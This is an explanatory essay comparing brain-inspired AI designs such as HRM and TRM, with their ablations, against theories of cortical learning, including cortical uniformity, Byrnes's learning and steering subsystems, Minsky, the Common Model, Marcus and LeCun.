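fast state ← f_L(fast state, slow state, puzzle), repeated T times

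slow state ← f_H(slow state, fast state), once

Both modules are four-layer transformers. The slow one is meant to plan and the fast one to work out details. A network that keeps updating a single state tends to settle early, after which further steps change little. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new problem, and it starts settling again. In the published experiments, the fast module updated twice per cycle (T = 2) and the cycle ran twice, so one pass contained four fast updates and two slow ones. The model then computes its answer from the slow state.

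HRM repeats this whole process in an outer loop of up to 16 passes. Each pass produces an answer, and the next pass starts from the states the previous one reached. Training compares each pass's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every pass. The model also learns when to stop. If it runs all 16 passes, the computation is as deep as a network of 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers.

With 27 million parameters, HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger LLM, solved 34.5%, and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size solved 21%. The ordinary transformer lacked both HRM's hierarchy and its adaptive outer loop, so comparing their scores can't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

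Wang and colleagues also compared the trained model with a mouse brain using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions activity varies in. The ratio is 2 if activity varies equally in two directions, and about 1.2 if one direction has nine times the variance of the other. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for HRM's slow module and 30 for its fast one, whereas both were at about 41 in an untrained HRM. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is similarly higher in the high areas than in the low areas, by a factor of about 2.25.

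This resemblance was found afterwards, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The modules' roles are also less fixed than the labels "planner" and "worker" suggest. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) swapped and erased the two states while HRM was working. In Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the slow state, but in mazes, the fast state held the unfinished path.

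### Replacing the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The team then ran an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see what it contributes. They swapped HRM's two modules for a plain transformer with the same number of parameters and kept the rest of the training procedure.

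Even with untuned settings, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. With only one pass, the two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its lead.

The outer loop mattered much more than the hierarchy. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites figures from this analysis in which repeated passes raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the hierarchy raised it from 35.7% to 39%. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

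HRM's training data also mattered a lot. The model trained on the example pairs, but not the test answers, from the 400 puzzles it was tested on, as well as on 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize removed those 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's performance came from learning the particular puzzles in the test. Rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle also helped. The original work used 1,000 copies, but 300 were nearly as good.

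When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new input and an identification code, not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that code, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was absent from training. The codes also take up far more memory than the network. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts 449 million parameters for them, on top of the 27 million in the usual description of HRM.

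HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had tried supplying the examples directly. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but the codes did significantly better on ARC's small one. Using the codes is a reasonable engineering choice, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of the ability ARC-AGI was meant to measure.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps HRM's outer loop but drops its biological rationale. She interprets HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as working notes. In TRM, a single two-layer network updates the notes six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times in each pass.

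| Test | Plain transformer | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Hard Sudoku | 0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |

The version of TRM used for the ARC puzzles and mazes has 7 million parameters, and the version used for Sudoku has 5 million. Like HRM, TRM depends on identification codes, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy drops to zero when it gets the wrong code. The comparison with HRM is still informative because both models benefit from the codes.

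Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed TRM one feature at a time and measured its accuracy on Sudoku:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5% |
| One state for both notes and answer | 71.9% |
| Learning only from the last two updates | 56.5% |

The bottom row is the most damaging to HRM's biological argument. HRM calculated slopes only through the last update of each module, partly because its designers considered it implausible that a brain keeps the full history of its activity for learning. But a computer can keep that history, and TRM gained 31 points by calculating slopes through all seven updates of a cycle instead of the last two.

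Wang and colleagues wrote that brain rhythms, which regulate when learning occurs, also inspired the outer loop, in which the model is corrected after every pass. The loop clearly improves the result, but engineers probably did not need neuroscience to find it. The Universal Transformer, an earlier design, had already combined repeated refinement with a learned decision to stop, and TRM uses the loop without any reference to brains.

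### What survived of the idea

Later experiments are mostly consistent with the ablation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) compared separate modules with a shared one at the same total size. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, a grid that changes by fixed rules. The paper concluded that an explicit hierarchy isn't needed, and reported 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with a shared module and more stable training.

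Working at several speeds may be useful even if two modules are not. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use one state made of many channels, each updated by

channel ← (1 − a) × channel + a × new output

A channel with a = 1 keeps only the newest output, while one with a = 1/49 changes slowly. The model's answer comes from the slow channels. On Sudoku it scored 55% when every channel had a = 1, 82% when they all had a = 1/7, and 91% when the rates ranged from 1 to 1/49. The spread of timescales added 9 points over the uniform 1/7 rate. This somewhat supports the finding that HRM started from, although machine learning researchers had built networks with several timescales long before HRM.

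HRM's designers come closest to a reply in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model version of HRM with a billion parameters and compared it with other designs that used about the same training compute. On DROP, a reading test, it scored 82.2%, compared with 76.2% for a transformer that repeats its layers without a hierarchy and 77% for the best ordinary transformer, which had three billion parameters.

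These results support the architecture more strongly than the ARC-AGI results do, but other changes together improved the model more. On school mathematics problems, an ordinary transformer scored 48.4%. Training it to predict only the answers, and not the questions, raised this to 69.8%. Letting it read each question in both directions raised it to 75.1%, and switching to the HRM architecture raised it to 84.5%. The architecture accounts for about 9 of the 36 points gained. HRM-Text also differs from the repeating transformer in having two sets of weights as well as two speeds, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the two speeds, which are the feature that came from the brain.

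### What an ablation can establish

A biological explanation and a high score are not enough to show that a feature borrowed from the brain works. HRM had both in June 2025, but only an ablation that August showed that the brain-inspired feature contributed little to the score. Anyone who claims that such a feature works should test it against an ordinary alternative, keeping the data, training and computation as similar as possible.

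An ablation measures what a part adds to one design on one task, and the same part may add more or less elsewhere. HRM's hierarchy added nothing with one pass, helped with several, and helped less as the number of passes grew further. Merging the notes and the answer into one state lowered TRM's score by 15.5 points, yet Glass and colleagues used a single state and outperformed TRM, because their model's slow channels served the same purpose as the separate answer.

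HRM is also too narrow a test to show that AI has nothing to learn from brains. It tested one idea about architecture, mostly on puzzles, and convolution, another brain-inspired architectural idea, has succeeded. Asterisk argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that neuroscience has more to offer on training signals, meaning what a brain rewards or corrects, and when. Replacing HRM's two modules with a transformer didn't test this, because both versions trained on the same signal, the correct answer to the puzzle.

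## Theories of how the brain learns

HRM borrowed a hierarchy from the brain, but many neuroscientists are more struck by how similar the parts of the cortex look. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle found that the cells in a vertical column of a cat's cortex responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 he proposed that such columns repeat one basic circuit across the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, and that areas for sight, hearing and movement differ mainly in what they connect to. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says the human cortex has 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells.

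Supporters of cortical uniformity infer that the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm. Areas of an adult's cortex can still contain very different learned mechanisms, because they receive different data and may have different objectives. Similarly, one transformer can learn to write text and another to control a robot.

The cortex varies from one area to another. Byrnes's *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, revised in 2026, lists differences in the number and thickness of the layers, the shapes of the cells and the long-range wiring, and cites a 2016 map with 180 distinguishable areas. He thinks these are variations in the settings and architecture of one algorithm. Part of his evidence is that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex. Two unrelated algorithms, such as one that sorts a list and one that solves logic puzzles, have no useful series of intermediates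 between them.

But nobody knows what the repeated circuit computes. Byrnes says there are dozens of conflicting theories of the six layers. Circuits that look alike could also follow different learning rules, so anatomy alone can't establish that there is only one algorithm. A better test is to change the input an area receives and see what it learns.

### Vision in the auditory cortex

Ferrets are born before the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, has grown fibres into the cortex. This allows surgeons to redirect visual signals to the auditory cortex. They destroy one of the usual targets of the fibres from the eye and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how fibres from the eye then grow into this part of the thalamus. It still connects to the auditory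 cortex, so it now sends visual signals there.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four of these ferrets. Cells in the auditory cortex preferred stripes at particular angles, as sharply as cells in normal visual cortex. Cells with similar preferences formed patches, which met at "pinwheels", points with every angle arranged around them. This map of preferred angles was less orderly than usual, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The wiring within the cortex had also changed, with a single site connected to about 12 patches of cells, as in visual cortex, instead of the 4 or so in normal auditory cortex.

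In the same year, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as sight. They rewired only one side of the brain, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. Using the normal side, the ferrets learned to go one way for a light and the other way for a sound. The researchers then showed a light where only the rewired side could detect it. The ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. They would have gone the other way if they had experienced the light as a sound.

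*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes how the researchers confirmed which pathway the ferrets were using. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex removed the response to light and left the response to sound. The ferrets could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

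Makin and Krakauer accept these results but dispute the usual interpretation, that experience gave the auditory cortex a new function. The animals detected lights and compared the spacing of stripes, but the researchers never tested whether the animals could use the map of angles. Auditory and visual cortex also start with similar circuits, and the original researchers suggested that such areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer say it's an open question whether the frontal cortex, which lacks the features of a primary sensory area, would have learned to see.

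Their interpretation is more compatible with cortical uniformity than it sounds. If two sensory areas can process each other's input because they perform the same operations, they may well share an algorithm. But the experiment can't show whether the rest of the cortex shares it too.

Evidence from blind people is weaker. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. But Makin and Krakauer point out that these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that senses touch in the reading hand. Visual cortex shouldn't matter more than touch cortex if it has only taken over some of the work of touch. The effects of such pulses also spread through the brain. In blind people, most of the visual cortex's responses to touch and sound occur in its higher areas, which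 may respond to several senses in sighted people as well. Blindness may therefore strengthen existing inputs.

### Universal learner or evolved modules

The brain could have one learning algorithm and still owe most of its abilities to evolution. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that evolution provided a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, but that people learn every significant mental procedure during their lives. He regards AIXI as one formal version of a universal learning machine, though "as dumb as a rock in any practical sense".

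The opposing view, evolved modularity, comes mainly from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They describe the mind as a collection of programs that each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators. In their view, learning mostly supplies these programs with data. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a related view, partly because natural selection can improve a complex system more easily if its parts can change separately. He also argues that different learning problems need different methods. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by adding up the distances and directions it has walked, but this method would not help an animal learn a song.

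Brain anatomy gives this view some support. The same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and damage to one area can take away a particular ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replies that an area may become visual simply because it receives signals from the eyes, and that damage to a learned mechanism would cause a specific loss just as damage to an inborn one would.

His reply explains the regular layout better than it explains the effects of early brain damage. If any area of cortex could learn any task, babies who have a stroke around birth should often recover fully, but Makin and Krakauer report that most have lifelong disabilities. Some children develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they use the matching areas on the right, which already contribute to language in healthy people.

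Animals' inborn abilities are evidence for modules in the cortex, rather than a universal learner, only if the cortex produces them. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt without lessons, but spiders have no cortex and the foal may be relying on its brainstem and spinal cord.

Both sides can use the rewired ferrets' poor eyesight as evidence. A supporter of modules can say that auditory cortex is built for sound and can only make do with vision. A supporter of universal learning can say it is remarkable that auditory cortex learned to see at all, and can attribute the poor result to the surgery, as Cannell does. To test these explanations, researchers would have to give normal visual cortex the same damaged and incomplete input. If it produced no better vision than the rewired auditory cortex, the surgery would explain the poor eyesight, but if it produced much better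 vision, visual cortex would have some built-in advantage.

Even that kind of advantage could come from inductive bias. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the cortex as starting out as a sheet with the same layers throughout. Gradients of signalling molecules then give each region an identity, and nerve activity helps form the finer structures within it. The cortex could therefore use a general learning algorithm whose settings differ between regions. That would be less built-in structure than Cosmides and Tooby's argument needs, but more than the phrase "universal learner" suggests.

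### Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, has proposed what the common algorithm does, which cortical uniformity doesn't specify. He divides the neocortex into roughly 150,000 columns, each containing several hundred of the smaller units that Byrnes counts. In his Thousand Brains theory, every column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where the sensor is on the object. Each model is a kind of map, and the column uses movement to select which part of the map to check next.

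Columns that sense different parts of an object identify it by combining their lists of possible objects, which Hawkins calls voting. Suppose one fingertip feels a smooth curve, which fits a mug, a bowl or a bottle, and another feels a handle, which fits a mug or a suitcase. Only the mug is on both lists. A single finger could also identify the mug by moving over it, but it would take longer.

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has turned the theory into open-source software called Monty. In simulations from 2025, Monty learned 77 household objects by moving a sensor over them, then identified the objects and estimated their orientation. Voting between modules made recognition faster. Monty could also add new objects without relearning the old ones.

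This is evidence that learning through movement and voting works for recognising objects, but it is weak evidence about how the cortex works. Monty's designers programmed in the three-dimensional maps and the rules for comparing them, whereas the theory has to explain how neurons produce both. Hawkins thinks people use the same kind of map for language and abstract ideas, but Monty has not been shown to do this for either.

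### The learner and what steers it

Byrnes accepts cortical uniformity but thinks the learner is only part of the explanation. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its output is no use to the animal until it has learned something. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex and the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions), together about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, about 10%. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution wired most of it in advance, and it works from birth.

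A system can learn from scratch and still have a lot of inborn structure. An untrained neural network produces random output, but it already has a learning algorithm, an architecture and an inductive bias. Whether the cortex learns from scratch is also a separate question from whether it is uniform. Byrnes says the cortex could learn from scratch even if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, although he doesn't think it does run that many.

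One piece of evidence comes from cells that mix their inputs before other cells learn from them. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of these mixing cells, and Byrnes thinks their detailed connections are random, partly because genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. Cells that receive a random mixture can't use it until they have learned what it means.

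Evidence from babies is harder to interpret. Byrnes cites reviews that attribute newborn behaviour mainly to areas below the cortex. But researchers still disagree about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or stick out their own tongues at anything interesting. A three-month-old has also had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Byrnes acknowledges that psychologists who favour evolved modules, including Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, would probably reject the claim that the cortex starts out useless.

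*Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* explains why an animal needs both subsystems. A dark shape that expands overhead is often a bird of prey, and mice have an inborn circuit in the brainstem that detects it and makes them run. Evolution couldn't have connected the running circuit to a bird detector in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own, cruder sense of sight. The visual cortex is still useful because it can learn patterns that evolution couldn't anticipate, such as the look of a particular tree.

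The same separation creates a problem for motivation. People feel shame in front of a respected colleague, but the steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls thought assessors, probably in the striatum and nearby structures. *The “Long-Term Predictor”, and TD Learning* explains how one might learn to prepare the body for food:

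1. The assessor receives signals from the cortex about what the animal is sensing, thinking and planning. From these it predicts how much digestive enzyme the animal needs.
2. Most of the time, the steering subsystem accepts the prediction and produces that amount.
3. If food arrives and there is too little enzyme, the steering subsystem overrides the prediction and produces more. If production continues for a long time and no food arrives, it stops production.
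4. Each override gives the assessor an error to learn from. Connections from thoughts that usually come before food grow stronger, and misleading ones grow weaker.

Eventually the thought of going to lunch starts digestion, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of lunch. When thoughts change between overrides, each new prediction also serves as the target for the one before it, as in temporal-difference learning. Byrnes proposes a similar predictor for each of many bodily reactions, and another for how good or bad a thought is overall. This overall prediction guides decisions.

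### Laughter as a test case

Byrnes works out the scheme in detail in *A Theory of Laughter*. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practise fighting without starting a real fight. Rats make ultrasonic chirps when they play or someone tickles them. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem has an inborn rule that makes an animal laugh when it has some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety.

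Tickling a baby meets both conditions directly. The touch is sudden and lands on a vulnerable part of the body, but the baby is with someone familiar. Thought assessors can then extend the rule to situations it did not evolve to cover. Suppose a father always growls like a monster before he tickles his daughter, and the connection from "growling father" to her laughter assessor starts at 0. The tickling produces a laughter signal of 1, so the first error is 1. If each game corrects half the remaining error, the connection rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Soon the growl makes her laugh before the tickling starts.

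Jokes need two thoughts. If a friend says there is a spider on someone's shoulder and then points out that it's plastic, one assessor links the first thought to danger and another links the second to safety. Thoughts can change several times a second, but Byrnes thinks bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the two signals overlap. The joke would fail if the threat were convincing enough to outweigh the evidence of safety, or if the spider were so obviously plastic that it caused no alarm.

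Rats without a cortex play much as other rats do, which fits the idea that the basic drive to play lies elsewhere in the brain. But the evidence for the laughter rule is incomplete. Asterisk reports that researchers have found the circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes is more cautious, because researchers have located a midbrain area associated with laughter but not the cells that would combine signals of danger and safety. He suspects those cells are in the hypothalamus and suggests tracing the connections into the midbrain area to find them. The theory is also flexible enough to fit most jokes after the fact, and Byrnes says that readers who call it unfalsifiable would have a fair point.

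### Marblestone's many training signals

Adam Marblestone, who presents Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, thinks the main thing AI researchers can still learn from the brain is how its training signals work. He thinks evolution gave the brain far more of these signals than an LLM gets, and that they target different parts of the brain and are arranged so that simple lessons prepare it for harder ones.

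In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman used a computer model to show how a brain might learn to recognise hands and where people are looking, starting with only two simple detectors. One detects events in which one thing makes another move, and the other detects faces. The things that cause movement are often hands, so the model learns to recognise hands from these events. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model then learns from hands and faces together to recognise where someone is looking. Following another person's gaze is useful for learning by imitation.

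Songbirds provide evidence that brains calculate elaborate rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without changing it. The reward depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires.

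Marblestone also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which make up much of the steering subsystem. He would expect this if evolution had built many specific instructions into these areas and left the cortex as a more generic learner. But these areas also control breathing, temperature, hormones and reflexes, so they might need many cell types even if few of them train the cortex.

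The fruit fly provides better evidence for multiple training signals. It has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of conditions, mostly inside the fly's body, and send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. A brain would need this arrangement to train many predictors at once. However, Byrnes's theory requires hundreds or thousands of predictors in people, and nobody has mapped the equivalent human circuits.

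Marblestone says that neither the biology nor the algorithms are fully worked out, and that testing the theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and several years. Testing his claim about AI would instead mean training the same network with and without a set of brain-like signals, using the same data and computation, to see whether the signals made it learn more or faster. The 2012 model suggests that a few well-chosen signals can help with a narrow task, but it doesn't show that they would improve a network that already learns from trillions of words, many of them about hands, faces and what people are looking at.

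### What fits in the genome

Cannell and Byrnes both use the size of the genome to argue that the brain must learn most of what it knows. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to store, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Cannell gives the brain about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 36.5 bits. A list of the target of every synapse would therefore take

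10^14 × 36.5 bits ≈ 3.65 × 10^15 bits ≈ 460 terabytes

This list is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, even without the strength of each connection. The problem doesn't arise for very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and around 7,000 synapses, so a similar list takes less than 8 kilobytes, which would fit easily into its genome of about 25 megabytes.

Byrnes concludes that the human brain must rely on a compact learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people have since used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. A learner that could discover these things must exploit very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He concedes that the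 learner's architecture could be fairly complicated, but thinks engineers could copy the necessary details from neuroscience.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different conclusion from the same gap. A genome too small to list connections can still contain rules for making them. A one-sentence rule such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours of another type" can wire up a billion cells. Zador argued that evolution has found compact rules whose results are useful at birth, and that most animal behaviour depends more on this inborn wiring than on clever learning. He and his colleagues later compressed the weights of some trained networks by several orders of magnitude and recovered much of their performance without further training.

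The genome's size is consistent with both conclusions. The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections separately, but neither Byrnes nor Zador claims that it does. It could still hold a complicated learning algorithm, since even 1% of it is 7.5 megabytes, enough for nearly 200,000 lines of code at 40 characters each. Byrnes's case therefore depends more on his argument from human inventions than on the genome's size.

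His strongest reply to Zador is that a claim about the whole brain may not hold for each of its parts. Compact wiring rules could build a brainstem that works at birth and a cortex that has to learn. The dispute then depends on how useful the cortex is before it has learned anything, which researchers would have to test by experiment because they can't infer it from the genome's size.

### Have engineers already found the algorithm?

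Some of Byrnes's readers object that, if the cortex uses a simple, general learning algorithm, existing neural networks may already have something close to it. Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, has made a similar case. The code that defines and trains a transformer is far smaller than a genome. Much of the cortex's work is finding patterns in sensory input and predicting what comes next, which is also how an LLM starts to learn. Cannell also noted in 2015 that some image networks had developed representations like those in visual cortex.

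Byrnes answers that two general learning algorithms can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same resources, as the LSTM and the transformer do. There is a gap to explain, since Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words in the first dozen years. But the child also sees, touches and acts, and has whatever inductive bias evolution provided. The gap might come from the learning algorithm, the training signals, the data or all three, so it doesn't show that the cortex has a fundamentally better algorithm.

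Byrnes also argues that people can start a new job, or learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains, whereas engineers have to adapt AI systems to new work. This fairly describes human flexibility, but agents built on LLMs now do a growing share of this adaptation themselves.

Another objection is that someone would have found a much better algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes replies that simple, valuable ideas can take a long time to discover. His examples are wheels on suitcases and the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

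Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a better algorithm exists. He says a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let engineers build a simulation that could see, speak, reason and run a company. He calls today's simulations "unimpressive toy models". Transformers, which owe little to neuroscience, already do much of what he expects from such a simulation.

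## Intelligence as several distinct algorithms

Byrnes and Cannell expect one learning algorithm to account for most of what people can do. The several-algorithms view holds that some abilities require procedures with incompatible properties, so no single procedure can carry out all of them.

A procedure that gives similar inputs the same answer suits reading handwriting, because a slightly crooked 7 should still be read as a 7. The same procedure fails at checking passwords, where an entry with one wrong character must be rejected.

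This shows at most that an intelligent system must contain several procedures, but not where they come from. Many supporters of the view also claim that training one network won't produce some of these procedures, so designers have to build them in. Most of the dispute is about this further claim.

### From building blocks to the Common Model

Minsky reached this view by building a robot with Seymour Papert and their students in the late 1960s. The robot used a camera and a hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how they wrote hundreds of small programs for it, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and found that no single method worked well by itself. For example, the robot could rarely work out a block's shape from vision alone, and also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. According to the Academy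 of Achievement's summary, Minsky and Papert concluded that different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms.

Minsky's resulting theory, the Society of Mind, divides the mind into agents that are each simple enough to understand. Agents can store knowledge in different forms, so most can't use each other's messages, and they cooperate by switching one another on and off. The most common kind of agent is the K-line. When a person solves a problem, a new K-line connects to the agents that were active, and activating it later returns the mind to a similar state. Minsky thought the variety among agents made people resourceful. *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* describes how, when one method fails, a mind can try another or pass the problem to a different family of agents.

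Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments. The robot is also limited evidence, because it showed that the methods of the 1960s were inadequate on their own but didn't rule out a better method.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, calls intelligence a "supersystem" of interdependent parts and describes it at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The parts specialise in internal jobs, as the heart specialises in supplying oxygen rather than catching prey. Yudkowsky blames many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain everything. He grants that neural networks can learn many kinds of problem, but says this does not make them complete minds. He expected a designer to plan the subsystems. LLMs are evidence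 against this because they acquired broad abilities without such a plan, although a trained network may still contain its own subsystems.

The most developed version of the view comes from cognitive architectures, which are fixed layouts for simulating a mind. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, put the number in active use at about 50. Researchers compared two of the best known, Soar and ACT-R, and drew from them a shared outline called the Common Model of Cognition. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, list its modules:

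- Working memory holds the current situation and goals, and connects the other modules.
- Procedural memory holds skills, usually as rules.
- Declarative memory holds facts and experiences.
- Perception brings in information from the senses.
- Motor control carries out movements.

The model works in cycles, each of which takes about 50 milliseconds in people. In each cycle, procedural memory finds the rules that match working memory and selects one action. If the goal is to make tea and the kettle is empty, the action might be to fill the kettle. Each action changes working memory, which affects which rules match next.

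Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that the ACT-R architecture is mainly used to model human behaviour, while Soar is mainly used to build capable agents. ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of slots, and Soar has no such limit. When Soar can't choose an action, it opens a "substate" that records the reason, and it can reason there about what to do.

Neither architecture has a separate module or algorithm for planning, which comes from running many ordinary cycles. This modular theory does, however, have different learning methods for skills and facts. Skills improve through reinforcement learning and by combining rules, whereas declarative memory changes by adding new facts and adjusting the numbers that determine which fact is recalled.

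*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) calls the Common Model brain-inspired and says that large-scale neuroscience data support it. This counts in the model's favour, but such systems are weaker in how they get their knowledge. Bennett and Gobet describe a Soar model that could turn the phrase "feline with mane" into "lion", but only by using databases that people had compiled. They ask whether the answer came from the model or from the people who wrote the entries. Sutton would expect a system like this to stop improving when its authors have no more time to add to it.

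### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus's objection to relying on neural networks alone began with research on how children learn the past tense. People can add "-ed" to a verb that resembles no other, and they immediately understand what it means for one politician to have "out-Gorbacheved" another. The networks of the time depended much more on similarity to words in their training data.

In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, Marcus tells the physicist Brian Greene about a 1998 experiment that isolates the problem. He trained networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. The networks could copy most new numbers ending in that digit but failed on numbers ending in the other one.

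If every training number ends in 0, the network can get the last digit right by always answering 0, so it has no examples from which to learn that this digit should depend on the input. Similarly, the fully connected network for counting dark cells had no examples from which to learn how the last two cells affect the count, because those cells were always light in its training strips.

A conventional program doesn't have this problem, which Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) attributes to four ideas. A variable is a placeholder, such as x, and an instance is a particular value, such as 1011. A binding ties the variable to the instance, and an operation applies to the variable whatever its value. The instruction "return x" therefore copies every number correctly, including numbers nobody has entered before. Marcus wants hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine networks that learn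 from data with explicit symbolic rules. Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) calls this the most promising path to robust reasoning, particularly in applications that need structured knowledge and explanations.

The 1998 result is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A network that applied the same weights to every digit would copy the last one correctly. Marcus could fairly answer that sharing weights this way builds in an operation over a variable, but the disagreement is then about which inductive bias a network needs. LLMs also learn some operations of this type without anyone programming the rule. Their induction heads can continue a repeated pattern even when its tokens are random.

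Other researchers reject the hybrid approach. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, and a rule that either applies or doesn't has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Sutton says in the same article that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

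### LeCun's modules and the JEPA

LeCun also wants several modules, but he wants them to learn and to avoid explicit symbols. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he left Meta to build such systems at his own company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in funding. His main complaint about LLMs, made in a September 2026 lecture that Leiphone published in Chinese as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, is that they produce each token by passing their input through a fixed series of layers. He calls this a reaction without reasoning, and says LLMs compensate by writing far more tokens than the answer needs.

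In his six-module design, the world model predicts the results of the actor's proposed actions, and the cost module scores those predictions. Short-term memory tracks states and their costs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) divides the cost into two parts. Designers fix the intrinsic cost, which represents basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger, and a critic learns to predict its future values. This arrangement resembles Byrnes's steering subsystem and thought assessors.

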